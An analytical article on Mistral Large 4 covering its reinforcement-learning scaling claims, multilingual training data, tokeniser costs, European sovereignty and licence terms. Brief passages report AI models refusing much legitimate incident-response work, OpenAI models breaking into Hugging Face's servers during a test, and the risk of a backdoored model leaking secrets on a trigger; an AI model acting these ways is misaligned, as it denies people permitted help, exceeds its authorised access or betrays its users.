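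This is a large operation by 2026 standards, but not an exceptional one. Xiaomi trained on 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, so Mistral's daily amount equals four to six of those steps. Xiaomi put the cost of its reinforcement learning at $2.6 million, with generation and training each accounting for about 44% and grading for 13%. The Chinese company MiniMax reports a much larger system in *Forge V2.0* (2026), for models of 3 trillion parameters on clusters of 10,000 chips.

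### From the preview to the release

The preview scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model completes by typing commands in a terminal. After three more weeks of reinforcement learning, the released model scored 41% and wrote 30% fewer tokens. It wrote about half as many tokens per solved task, so the improvement did not come from longer reasoning.

The 13-point gap is probably too large to be luck. If the test had 100 tasks and each model tried them once, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 7 points. If each model tried the tasks several times, a 13-point gap would be even stronger evidence of a real difference.

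The comparison has no control, however. Mistral also used feedback from customers, changed the reasoning settings, and may have added training tasks that resemble the test, so nobody outside the company can isolate the effect of additional computation. A controlled comparison would continue training the preview in several ways, with and without the new tasks, and test all the models with the same program.

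Mistral may not have measured both scores in the same way. In its October preview post, Mistral attributed its Terminal-Bench figures to private tests by Artificial Analysis, before the testing program was public, but in the release post it labeled the preview's 28% as self-reported. The combined coding index also casts doubt on whether the scores are comparable. The preview scored 49.8%, exactly the average of three tests including Terminal-Bench, while the released model scored 48%. If the index still consists of the same three tests, either the scores on the other two fell by about 9 points on average or the test conditions changed.

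The released model is very likely better at terminal work than the preview, and it uses fewer tokens to do it. One pair of scores is not enough to tell how much of this is due to reinforcement learning, whether other abilities improved as much, or what another three weeks would bring.

### "No signs of saturation"

Mistral also says that gains "continue to accelerate, with no signs of saturation". Published research gives some reason to expect further gains, but also suggests that an approaching limit is hard to detect during a training run.

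Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, L is its ceiling, C is the computation used so far, M is the computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted the second half well.

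Two scores are not enough to fit such a curve. For illustration, treat the preview as the starting point, set B to 1 and assume a constant amount of computation per week. A ceiling of 45% and a ceiling of 80% then fit Mistral's results equally well:

| Terminal-Bench 4.0 score | If the ceiling is 45% | If the ceiling is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 28% | 28% |
| Three weeks later | 41% | 41% |
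| Six weeks later | 43% | 49% |
| Twelve weeks later | 44% | 58% |

Mistral has seen many intermediate scores and may know which case is closer. Even so, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not reliably determine the ceiling from its own runs, because they stopped before the plateau. It also notes that the curve is steepest in the middle, so we would expect fast progress from a model about halfway to its limit.

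Other work describes steady progress with no visible ceiling. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds a log-linear relationship in mathematics, in which each doubling of resources brings a similar improvement. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it designed its training to sustain this kind of improvement over many thousands of steps. Xiaomi's model rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on a software engineering test over its training run. But when progress is log-linear, equal gains require more and more training. If one month of training brings ten points, the next ten take another month, and the ten after that take two.

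"Accelerate" is the more doubtful half of Mistral's claim. With constant computation per week, a log-linear curve and the S-curve with B = 1 both slow down from the start. Acceleration is possible early in training if the S-curve is steeper, or if Mistral kept adding GPUs, better tasks or better methods. Mistral published no training curve with the claim, so it is impossible to tell whether progress accelerated.

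The ceiling also depends on the method. Khatri and colleagues raised theirs from 52% to 61% by computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers, and their final recipe had a higher ceiling than the others they tested, including Mistral's from 2025. These results come from a small model and may not carry over to coding agents, but they suggest that if Large 4 reached a plateau, Mistral could make further progress by changing the method or the tasks.

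### Low, medium and high reasoning

Mistral recommends the low reasoning mode for simple tasks, medium for everyday tasks, and high, the default, for the hardest. Low replaces an earlier setting, "none", which meant no reasoning. Small 4 had only "none" and "high".

The modes most likely use the same parameters. A common approach is to include the chosen level in the prompt during training and penalise long answers more heavily at lower levels, so that the model learns to match the length of its answers to the level. Mistral's 2025 recipe already included a mild length penalty, but only for answers close to the maximum length. Xiaomi compares the successful solutions to a task and gives the more efficient ones a higher reward. Mistral has not said which technique it used.

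Stanciuc reports that Mistral made the high mode 50% more efficient. This may be the same improvement as the 30% reduction in output tokens, because using 30% fewer tokens per task allows 43% more tasks with the same number of tokens. The two figures could also come from different sets of tasks.

A test score for Large 4 is meaningful only if the mode used is also reported. The 41% on Terminal-Bench probably comes from the high mode, and someone who runs the model in the low mode to save money should expect a lower score.

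### The same training environment for customers

Mistral says that Large 4 uses the same "training, customization, and RL environment" that it offers customers through a product called Mistral Forge. (MiniMax's Forge is an unrelated system.)

"Environment" can mean the platform on which programs run, as in ordinary software, or a task together with its tools and scoring, as in reinforcement learning. Mistral probably means the platform, so customers would get the programs that run rollouts, score them and update the parameters. The tasks Mistral built for Large 4 would be worth more to a competitor than these programs, but Mistral does not say in the announcement that they are included.

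A shared platform would still be useful because Mistral has tested it on a model with a trillion parameters, so customers do not have to solve the problems of outdated rollouts and mismatched programs themselves. Companies that would rather not depend on Mistral can download the weights and try open training programs such as verl, NeMo RL, Slime and prime-rl, but they would have to check whether these support Large 4. NVIDIA lists all four as working with its rollout software.

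Neither route includes a way to score the model on the customer's own work. An insurer that wants to train the model on claims needs many past cases, the right decision for each, and a check that the model cannot pass by chance or by exploiting a loophole. Training all of the model's parameters also takes far more memory than running it, so many customers will probably train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged.

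## What training on 160 languages means

In one sentence of its preview announcement, Mistral wrote as a "fun fact" that a "significant share" of Large 4's training data was multilingual and spanned more than 160 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union. It did not give a percentage, list the languages or state how much text it used for any of them.

The sentence is about training data, but some who repeated it changed its meaning. Franzen stayed close to it, writing that Mistral trained the model across more than 160 languages. Deutscher reported that the model can answer questions in that many languages, and Unsloth's guide to running Large 4 lists them as supported. These claims differ because a model may be unable to hold a conversation in a language that occurs in its training data, and it may answer well in a language that its developer never tested and makes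 no promises about.

A language can be in the training data with very little text. If Mistral trained on 34 trillion tokens, in line with the estimate of about 10^25 FLOP for the run, a language with a hundred-thousandth of the data would have 340 million tokens, or perhaps 2,000 books. Text in 160 languages is also easy to find. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) drew on FineWeb2, a public collection of web text in more than 1,800 languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) used another, MADLAD-400, which has over 400. The number of languages is therefore of little use in judging a model without the amount of text in each.

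### 39 languages on the download page

Unsloth's copy of the weights on Hugging Face is tagged "39 languages". Hugging Face generates such tags from a list of language codes that the uploader puts at the top of the model card. Unsloth probably took the list from Mistral's official card, since a company that repackages a model has little reason to write its own. Readers can check the official card to confirm this and see which 39 languages they are.

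If the list is Mistral's, it is consistent with the figure of 160, since Mistral would be naming 39 languages as supported after also training on text in more than 120 others. Meta similarly sorted web text into 176 languages for its Llama 3 models but named only eight as supported in version 3.1. A list of 39 could include all 24 official EU languages and 15 more, such as Chinese, Arabic and Japanese.

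It would also be more definite than Mistral's promise for Large 3. On that model's card, Mistral AI claimed support for "dozens of languages" and named eleven, seven of them official EU languages. It did not name Finnish, Greek or Maltese. Even for the named languages, the claim of support is unverified until someone publishes test results.

### Mixing large and small languages

The web has vastly more English than Maltese. A developer who samples text in proportion to what exists will give the model almost no Maltese, so most developers raise the share of small languages. The usual formula is

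pᵢ = nᵢ^α / (sum of nⱼ^α over all languages)

where nᵢ is the number of tokens available in language i and pᵢ is its share of the training mix. With α = 1, the shares match the available text. With α = 0, every language gets the same share. Some papers give a temperature τ instead, where α = 1/τ. Foroutan and colleagues set τ to 3.3 in some of their runs, which makes α about 0.3.

Suppose a large language has 1,000 billion tokens, a small one has 1 billion, and the training run uses 500 billion. At α = 0.3, the large language is sampled 1,000^0.3, or 7.9, times as often as the small one, instead of 1,000 times as often. The small language's share rises from 0.1% to 11.2%, or 56 billion tokens. Since only 1 billion exist, training repeats the same text 56 times.

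Repeated text teaches less each time. Longpre and colleagues describe this with a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

worth = U × [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

U is the amount of distinct text, D is the total amount of training text including repeats, and λ sets how fast the benefit fades. The last column below uses λ = 0.1 as an example.

| α | Share of the large language | Share of the small language | Passes over the small language's text | Worth in new tokens |
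|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 15 | 8.6 billion |
| 0.3 | 88.8% | 11.2% | 56 | 11.0 billion |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 250 | 11.0 billion |

Going from 15 passes to 56 uses 41 billion more tokens of the training budget and gains the equivalent of 2.4 billion. Further passes add almost nothing. Longpre and colleagues saw this kind of flattening in real runs for Hindi and Swahili, which each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in their collection. Their multilingual runs used UniMax, a method that aims to give each language an equal share of the training but caps the number of passes over any language's text.

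Another way to get more text in a language is to translate it from another language. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (2024) describes models trained on English web pages and their machine translations into French, German and Spanish. Translation avoids repeating the same text, but the result covers the same subjects as the English pages and includes any errors the translation program makes. It also works worst for languages with little text, because a good translation program requires a lot of it. Mistral has not said how it weighted its languages, how often it repeated scarce text, or whether it used translations.

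### The same sentence in more tokens

The tokeniser also affects small languages, and users see the effect on their bills. Mistral's recent tokenisers start from the bytes in which a computer stores text and merge sequences that often occur together, so common words become single tokens. All languages share one limited vocabulary. Foroutan and colleagues used the tokeniser from Mistral NeMo, a 2024 model. Its vocabulary has about 131,000 entries. If Large 4's is the same size, an equal split among 160 languages would give each about 820 entries, far fewer than the number of common words in any of them.

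The opening sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights ("All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights") shows how the languages differ before any tokeniser touches them:

| Language | Words | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 63 | 63 |
| Finnish | 9 | 77 | 78 |
| Maltese | 9 | 71 | 73 |
| Greek | 12 | 83 | 154 |

A tokeniser of this type rarely joins separate words, so the sentence needs at least about one token per word and at most one per byte. English will be near the lower limit, at about 13 tokens, because all twelve words are common. Finnish has long words with case endings, such as "tasavertaisina", which a tokeniser will probably split. Each Greek letter takes two bytes, so a tokeniser needs more merges to form a whole Greek word. Maltese uses the Latin alphabet, which helps, but developers have little Maltese text from which to build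 a vocabulary.

There seem to be no published token counts for Large 4 in these languages. When Mistral introduced the NeMo tokeniser, it reported that the new tokeniser was about 30% more efficient than its previous one for French, German and several other languages, twice as efficient for Korean and three times as efficient for Arabic. Those figures compare two tokenisers on the same language, so a Greek customer can't use them to work out how many more tokens Greek takes than English. Large 4's tokeniser comes with the weights, so anyone can count the tokens in a set of translated documents within minutes.

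The consequences are easy to calculate once the ratio is known. The preview documentation from Mistral lists $0.68 per million input tokens and $2.09 per million output tokens, half of the higher prices shown beside them. Take a company that processes 10,000 letters, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output in English, and assume that the model writes 50 tokens per second:

| Tokens relative to English | Cost of 10,000 letters | Time to write one reply | Text that fits in the context window, in English words |
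|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17.25 | 10 seconds | 800,000 |
| 1.5 | $25.88 | 15 seconds | 540,000 |
| 2 | $34.50 | 20 seconds | 400,000 |
| 3 | $51.75 | 30 seconds | 270,000 |

Finnish, Greek and Maltese most likely fall between the second and last rows, judging by other tokenisers with vocabularies of this size. Doubling the tokens for the same document doubles the key-value cache and roughly quadruples the number of attention scores. The extra memory and computation are smaller if the model reasons in English before it answers in Finnish, because then only the prompt and the answer need more tokens.

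### Does each added language weaken the others?

When a model of fixed size is trained on more languages, it has to use the same parameters for all of them, so at some point it gets worse in each. This problem is called the curse of multilinguality. The opposite effect is transfer, in which text in one language improves the model in another. For example, a model that learns arithmetic from English text can apply some of what it learns in Polish.

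The evidence for the curse of multilinguality is strongest in small models. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained over 8,400 models of up to 45 million parameters, covering 250 languages. Adding a billion tokens in other languages helped a language with little text as much as adding 22% more of its own text. The same addition harmed a language with a billion tokens as much as removing 63% of them. Large 4 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so the size of the harm probably does not carry over to it.

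Later work with bigger models found much less decline. The 2024 study of translated web pages compared models trained on one, two, three and four languages, with 515 billion tokens each, and found no significant decline. But this was an easy test, because English, French, German and Spanish share an alphabet and the translations contained the same material.

Foroutan and colleagues trained models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in up to 400 languages. They kept English at 40% of the data throughout, so any decline in English performance had to come from competition for the model's capacity. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the prediction error on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. This isn't very surprising, because the 300 rarest languages make up a tiny part of the text in those proportions. With more weight on small languages, the error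 rose from 2.675 to 2.707, meaning the model gave the correct next token about 3% less probability on average. English benchmark scores changed by no more than the margin of error in either case.

In the same study, adding English hurt results in other languages only when it reduced the amount of text in those languages. With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, more English meant less of everything else, and results in the other languages began to worsen once English passed about 40%. When the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, it did no noticeable harm even at 60% of the mix.

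Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments, with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, and did find a curse, but a mild one. For K languages, N parameters and D tokens per language, they fitted the prediction error as

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

L∞ is the error that remains with unlimited parameters and text, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the error falls as either increases (this α is unrelated to the one for mixing languages). The fit gave φ = 0.11, so each added language uses up some capacity. It also gave ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present.

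From this they calculate that serving four times as many languages without getting worse in any takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens, which raises computation about 3.8 times. Each language then gets 32% less text than before, and transfer between languages makes up the difference. If Large 3's "dozens" of languages were 40, going to 160 would be a fourfold increase. Large 4 has 1.56 times as many total parameters as Large 3, which meets the requirement, but about 1.26 times as many active ones, which does not. Experiments on dense models cannot show which count to use. The calculation also assumes equal amounts of text in every language, which Mistral surely did not have.

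How much one language helps a model learn another depends partly on whether they share a script. Longpre and colleagues scored pairs of languages by how much text a bilingual model needs to match a model trained on one language alone. A score of zero means the second language made no difference, and a negative score means it hindered training. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. These results are fairly encouraging for Maltese, which is related to Arabic but uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed heavily from Italian. They are less encouraging for Greek, which doesn't share its script with another language.

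Training on 160 languages probably weakened Large 4's English very little. A trillion parameters provide a lot of capacity, and most of the 160 languages probably have so little text that they take up little of it. That shortage of text also limits what the model can have learned in those languages.

### Do experts specialise by language?

A mixture-of-experts model could in principle send different languages to different experts, which would reduce the competition between languages. Mistral's 2024 paper on Mixtral reported no clear assignment of experts to subjects, but it did not look closely at languages. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar et al., 2025) examined several open models and found that the first and last layers route tokens in language-specific ways, while the middle layers send text with the same meaning to similar experts whatever its language. The models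 also did better in languages whose middle-layer routing resembled that of English.

This fits the simple view that the outer layers process words and the middle layers process content. If it holds for Large 4, having 128 experts per layer helps mainly in the outer layers, and the model performs well in a language when it can reuse experts already trained on English.

Anyone with the hardware can use the released weights to test whether experts specialise by language. The test is to run the same documents through the model in translation, record the selected experts, and compare how often each one is active in each language. With an even load, each expert would process 3.1% of tokens. An expert that handled 20% of the Finnish tokens and 1% of the English ones would clearly have specialised.

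### Testing Large 4 language by language

The headline results in Mistral's two announcements include no scores for individual languages, but Mistral did publish some for an older model. *Magistral* reports that the company's 2025 reasoning model scored between 4.3 and 9.9 points lower than in English on a mathematics competition that Mistral had translated into French, Spanish, German, Italian, Russian and Chinese. These six languages are among the best documented in the world, so the gap for Maltese is probably larger.

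A useful test would measure each claim separately. To check whether the model learned a language at all, the test would use newly written documents that cannot have been in the training data, along with professional translations into every language on the list. It would add up the prediction error over each whole document, because the usual measure, error per token, depends on how finely the tokeniser cuts the text and would be misleading. A language the model has barely seen would have a much higher total.

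Belebele, a reading test from Meta, can measure how well the model understands a language. It has the same 900 multiple-choice questions in 122 language versions. For a model that gets 80% correct, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a gap of five points from English would be meaningful. A model may pick the right option in Maltese and still write poor Maltese, so native speakers should also rate free answers without knowing which model wrote them. Questions written locally, about Finnish tenancy law or Greek school history, would reveal whether a model that knows the language only knows about the English-speaking world.

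These tests should all use the same reasoning mode and include a comparison model, because otherwise a low score could mean that the translations were bad. The claim that the model supports these languages is the easiest to check, since Mistral only has to publish the list of languages and the minimum score it considers acceptable.

A user who finds Large 4 weak in one language can train it further on more text in that language. Longpre and colleagues found that, for models with 2 billion parameters, continuing to train a multilingual model worked better than starting from scratch until the new text reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Small languages will never have that much text, so adapting a model like Large 4 is the sensible choice for them.

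### What other developers disclose

Other multilingual models are much smaller than Large 4, but some have far better documented training data. Apertus is a Swiss model from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. EuroLLM and Teuken are publicly funded European projects that targeted the official EU languages from the start. The figures below come from the models' developers.

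| Model | Languages in training | Training tokens | Share not in English | Information about the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | more than 1,800 | 15 trillion | about 40% | sources named, programs to rebuild the data published |
| EuroLLM-9B | 35 | 4 trillion | published by language | sources and proportions described |
| Teuken-7B | 24 | 4 trillion | about 60% | sources and proportions described |
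| Qwen3 | 119, counting dialects | 36 trillion | not stated | general description |
| Mistral Large 4 | more than 160 | not stated | "significant" | one sentence |

The number of languages a model is trained on is also a poor guide to how well it writes any one of them. Apertus was trained on eleven times as many as Large 4, but that doesn't imply it writes better Greek. EuroLLM's 35 are closer to a list of languages its developers actually worked on. A "significant share" of non-English data can also mean very different amounts. Llama 3's training data was 8% non-English, according to Longpre and colleagues, while Teuken's was mostly non-English. Of 34 trillion tokens, 8% would be 2.7 trillion and 60% would be 20 trillion.

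Mistral has disclosed little about its training data for a while. NVIDIA's model card for a smaller model, *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, lists the type of training data as text and images and the collection method as "Undisclosed". The training data summary for Ministral 3 8B, a kind of document that EU law now requires, gave the amount of text only as an open-ended range. For Large 4, Mistral says it worked with companies in finance, engineering, shipping and other industries "to train ML4". Those companies may have supplied documents, designed practice tasks or only given advice, and these would have quite different effects on what the model knows.

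Mistral has reasons not to publish a detailed list of its sources, which would help competitors and invite copyright claims. But it could publish a table of tokens per language, before and after up-sampling, without revealing any source. A Maltese ministry would learn more about Large 4 from that table than from the number 160.

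## What is European about the model and what is open

Mistral markets Large 4 as a model for "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI that a customer or a country can keep using whatever a foreign company or government decides. Mistral's preview announcement amounts to the following argument:

1. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres in Europe and serves it from there.
2. Mistral operates its European service "independently of other digital service providers and under European law".
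3. Customers can download the weights and run the model themselves.
4. Customers therefore need not depend on a foreign supplier.

This argument depends mostly on the model being downloadable. A bank with the files on its own server could keep using Large 4 even if Mistral closed all its data centres, regardless of where the model was trained. Location and law matter more to customers who send their requests to Mistral. Most customers probably do, because running the model themselves would require a server with several of the most expensive GPUs on the market.

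### Where Mistral trained the model

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the company trained Large 4 on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral does not seem to have named the site.

Large 4 was most likely trained at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Mistral chose the site in February 2025, according to Quartz, and planned to open a facility there in the second quarter of 2026, with 13,800 GB300 GPUs and 44 megawatts of power. The 3,800 GPUs that trained Large 4 would be just over a quarter of that number. But Mistral had received other Grace Blackwell racks by July 2025, so the run may have used older equipment, at this site or another. Mistral also plans to use a data centre in Borlänge, Sweden, but it is due to open in 2027, too late for Large 4.

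Mistral's phrase "own datacenters" is more accurate for the computers than for the building. The French company Eclairion owns and runs the data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, according to BeBeez's *Mistral AI raises $830m in debt financing for data center in Paris* (2026). Mistral installs its hardware there as a tenant, so the site is still European, but Mistral depends on another company for the building.

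Seven banks lent Mistral the money for the GPUs. The loan has one tranche of about $720 million and another of €94 million, according to the law firm Gide, which advised Mistral. Together they come to about $830 million, or $60,000 per GPU. Five of the lenders are French, including the state investment bank Bpifrance. The other two are HSBC's continental European arm and the Japanese bank MUFG. Linklaters, which advised the lenders, calls it a limited-recourse loan, meaning that if the borrower stops paying, the lenders can mostly claim only the project's own equipment and income. Mistral could therefore lose these GPUs in a financial crisis and still own the model.

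Some of Mistral's computing capacity is for American companies. Gide says Mistral will make capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel available to Nvidia. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Microsoft committed in July to use part of Mistral's European GPU infrastructure, under a deal worth several billion dollars. Nothing suggests that either company has any influence over Large 4, but Mistral now relies partly on American customers to pay for its European data centres.

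Mistral also has large European customers. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM as buyers of multi-year units of computing. In September, Mistral raised €3 billion, which it will use to expand its infrastructure, according to *Mistral AI Raises €3bn for Sovereign AI* (Uffindell, 2026). The planned gigawatt is a hundred times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4, so Mistral has not yet built most of the European computing it is selling.

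### What "under European law" covers

Mistral's promise of independence applies only to one European deployment of Large 4. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4: offen, europäisch, nicht vorn* (2026) lists Microsoft Foundry, an Nvidia service and the American reseller OpenRouter as other ways to buy access. A company that uses the model through Microsoft relies on an American provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require such a provider to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored in Europe.

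Customers of Mistral's own service avoid that middleman. Their contract is with a French company, European data protection law applies, and they can take a dispute to a European court. They still depend on Mistral to set prices, keep the service running and keep the model available. What Mistral may do with their data depends on the contract. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes terms of service that give Mistral general permission to use customer data but allow it to train models on that data only in certain listed cases.

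A developer could also be forced to withdraw a model under European law. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A European company may reasonably prefer this risk to the American one, because the Commission is bound by EU law and the company can influence that law through its own government. But an authority could still cut off access in either case, and a customer who wants to avoid that has to run the weights itself.

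### The order of June 2026

Mistral's strongest evidence is that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now in effect licenses such models, although the executive order behind its testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

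A hospital group that had built its defence against cyberattacks on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model for 19 days, and could not have prevented this. The order would not have affected open weights running on the group's own server. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" is the top request from customers in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, and that nobody can cut off access once the weights are public. Guillaume Lample similarly told Ortiz (2026) in an interview for *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* that companies can build security systems on open weights without fearing that the developer will suddenly retire the model.

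The other part of Mistral's case concerns refusals. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. Nolan reports that Hugging Face's team tried to respond using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because of their safety rules. The team then switched to an open model from Z.ai.

Z.ai is Chinese, so the episode is good evidence for using open weights, but not for choosing European ones. The same is true of the June order, since downloaded Chinese models would also have kept working. Stock gives two further reasons to choose Mistral's open weights: China may restrict exports of its models, and a developer could train a model to leak a company's secrets.

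The first reason is weak for models that people already have. If nobody can cut off access to Large 4's weights, the same is true of GLM-5.3's. Export controls could only affect later versions, and the rules China proposed in October are fairly mild on this point. They would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new ones, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026).

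The worry about hidden behaviour is more serious, but it applies to every model. Nobody can yet inspect a trillion parameters and rule out that some rare phrase triggers an unwanted action. With Mistral, a European customer gets a company that it can sue and that European authorities can investigate. Mistral also points to the model's "clear lineage", but customers have to take this largely on trust while the training data is secret.

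### American chips

Large 4 depends on American hardware at every stage. Nvidia designs its GPUs in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most of their memory comes from South Korea. The United States can restrict exports of these GPUs even if they never enter the country, because its rules also cover foreign-made products that rely on American technology.

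Europe has already come close to such restrictions. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have set different limits on AI chip exports for different groups of countries. France was in the most favoured group, but Poland and several other EU members were not. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. Mistral could have kept buying GPUs for France under the rule, but the episode shows that an American government was ready to treat some EU countries differently from others.

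Losing access to chips would take effect much more slowly than losing access to a model, though. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 at once. If the United States blocked GPU sales to Mistral, the installed ones would keep running. If 5% of 3,800 GPUs failed each year and Mistral could not replace any, about 2,900 would still work after five years, more than enough to serve Large 4. Mistral would probably also lose Nvidia's technical support and software updates, which would hurt sooner.

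Mistral could therefore keep offering Large 4 for years but would struggle to train a competitive successor. Its expansion plans increase its dependence on Nvidia. At the power per GPU planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel, a gigawatt would power about 310,000 GPUs, and no European company makes a chip that could replace them. Nvidia is also a shareholder in Mistral and, if Gide's description holds, a customer. These ties make a voluntary break unlikely but give Mistral little bargaining power.

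Customers who run the weights themselves also depend on American companies. They can choose AMD's GPUs instead of Nvidia's, but AMD is American too. The usual place to download the weights is Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, so anyone who needs continued access should keep a copy of the files and the software that runs them.

Mistral's argument holds up reasonably well if "supplier" means the company that provides the model from day to day, but not if it means everyone whose products Mistral needs. By the second definition, hardly any AI in the world is sovereign, including most American AI, which needs chips from Taiwan. A more useful measure is how quickly an outsider could stop the customer's work. If the customer runs Large 4 on a local server, that would take years rather than hours.

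### Open weights and open source

Software is open source if its source code is available and its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains this definition, published a version for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may keep the data itself private if there is a legal reason, but they must describe it in detail.

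Open weights cover only the parameters, and the OSI regards them as significantly different from open source AI, as IntuitionLabs notes.

Large 4 falls short of open source for two separate reasons: its training data isn't public, and its licence restricts one kind of business. Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) also gives both. Maier mentions only the licence, but even with an unrestricted licence, the model would not be open source without public training data.

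Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits any use, including selling access to the model. Yet the model's entry in the European Open Source AI Index has no information on its pre-training or fine-tuning data. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the same index on the day of the release, accused Mistral of "open-washing" for presenting an open-weight model as open source.

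| | OSI definition | Large 3 | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | yes | yes | yes |
| Licence for any purpose | yes | yes | no, hosting excluded |
| Detailed information on training data | yes | no | no |
| Complete training code | yes | no | no |

Liesenfeld argues that nobody can properly evaluate a model's performance or test its legal compliance unless its training data is documented. This is right about copyright and privacy, which depend on what went into the model, but it goes too far about performance, since outsiders can test a model on newly written tasks that it cannot have seen. The missing data hardly affects users who only want to run and adapt Large 4, but it seriously limits researchers who want to know why the model behaves as it does.

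### What the licence allows

Mistral Large 4's licence terms were unknown for the first three weeks. On 9 October, Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reported that Mistral's documentation listed the licence as "Coming soon" and that its catalogue listed only "OPEN", while the other open models had named licences. Mistral now lists Large 4 under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence.

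The licence lets anyone use, modify, further train and redistribute the model, commercially or not. Anyone who redistributes the weights must include the licence notice. Unsloth already distributes its converted copies under the same licence.

The exception, in the second paragraph, is that a company running a "Model as a Service" business, itself or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. KIberblick summarises the definition as a business in which third parties reach the model through a programming interface or a hosted endpoint and have significant control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. The definition excludes selling a product in which the model only powers particular functions, and passing requests on to a model that somebody else operates.

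Whether the licence allows a product depends on whether customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", a phrase it doesn't define. A tax program that uses Large 4 to sort receipts is clearly allowed, but a writing assistant that lets customers type anything might not be. KIberblick's advice to ask Mistral before building such a product is sensible, but it leaves the developer dependent on Mistral's answer, which an open-source licence would have avoided.

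A company that hosts Large 4 for others also needs Mistral's permission for its other commercial uses of the model, including internal ones, and so do its affiliates. This makes the restriction broader than the common summary that only hosting requires a licence. It may also apply to a company that hosts only other models, depending on the exact wording of the definition, which the company's lawyers should check before anyone installs the files.

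Mistral's earlier *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to companies whose worldwide monthly revenue exceeds $20 million, so those companies have to pay. Large 4's license instead requires competitors to pay. Moonshot combines the two approaches for Kimi K3. According to KIberblick, it requires a separate agreement only once group revenue reaches $20 million, and very large products have to display the model's name.

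Mistral probably wants to protect its income from serving Large 4, which it paid to train, although it may have other reasons for the restriction. Under Apache 2.0, a larger cloud company could offer the model the same day at a lower price, and Mistral would get nothing. Under the restriction, companies can still use the model in their own work without charge.

### A bank, a cloud provider and a university

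| User | Large 3 (Apache 2.0) | Mistral's 2025 modified MIT licence | Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank, internal use | allowed | not allowed above $20 million a month | allowed |
| Small cloud provider, selling access | allowed | allowed | needs an agreement |
| University, research and teaching | allowed | unclear if its income is high | allowed |

The bank can use Large 4 in almost any way it could want. It can run the model on its own server, train it on its own documents and let employees ask it whatever they like. Stanciuc reports that the compressed version runs on as few as four Nvidia GPUs. The bank can also build the model into a customer chatbot that answers questions about accounts. It should first check whether another company in its group sells access to Large 4, because the affiliate clause would then apply to the bank as well. The bank also has to install updates itself,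 including the tighter safeguards Mistral plans for the coming months. Mistral is planning these because it has observed since the preview that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier.

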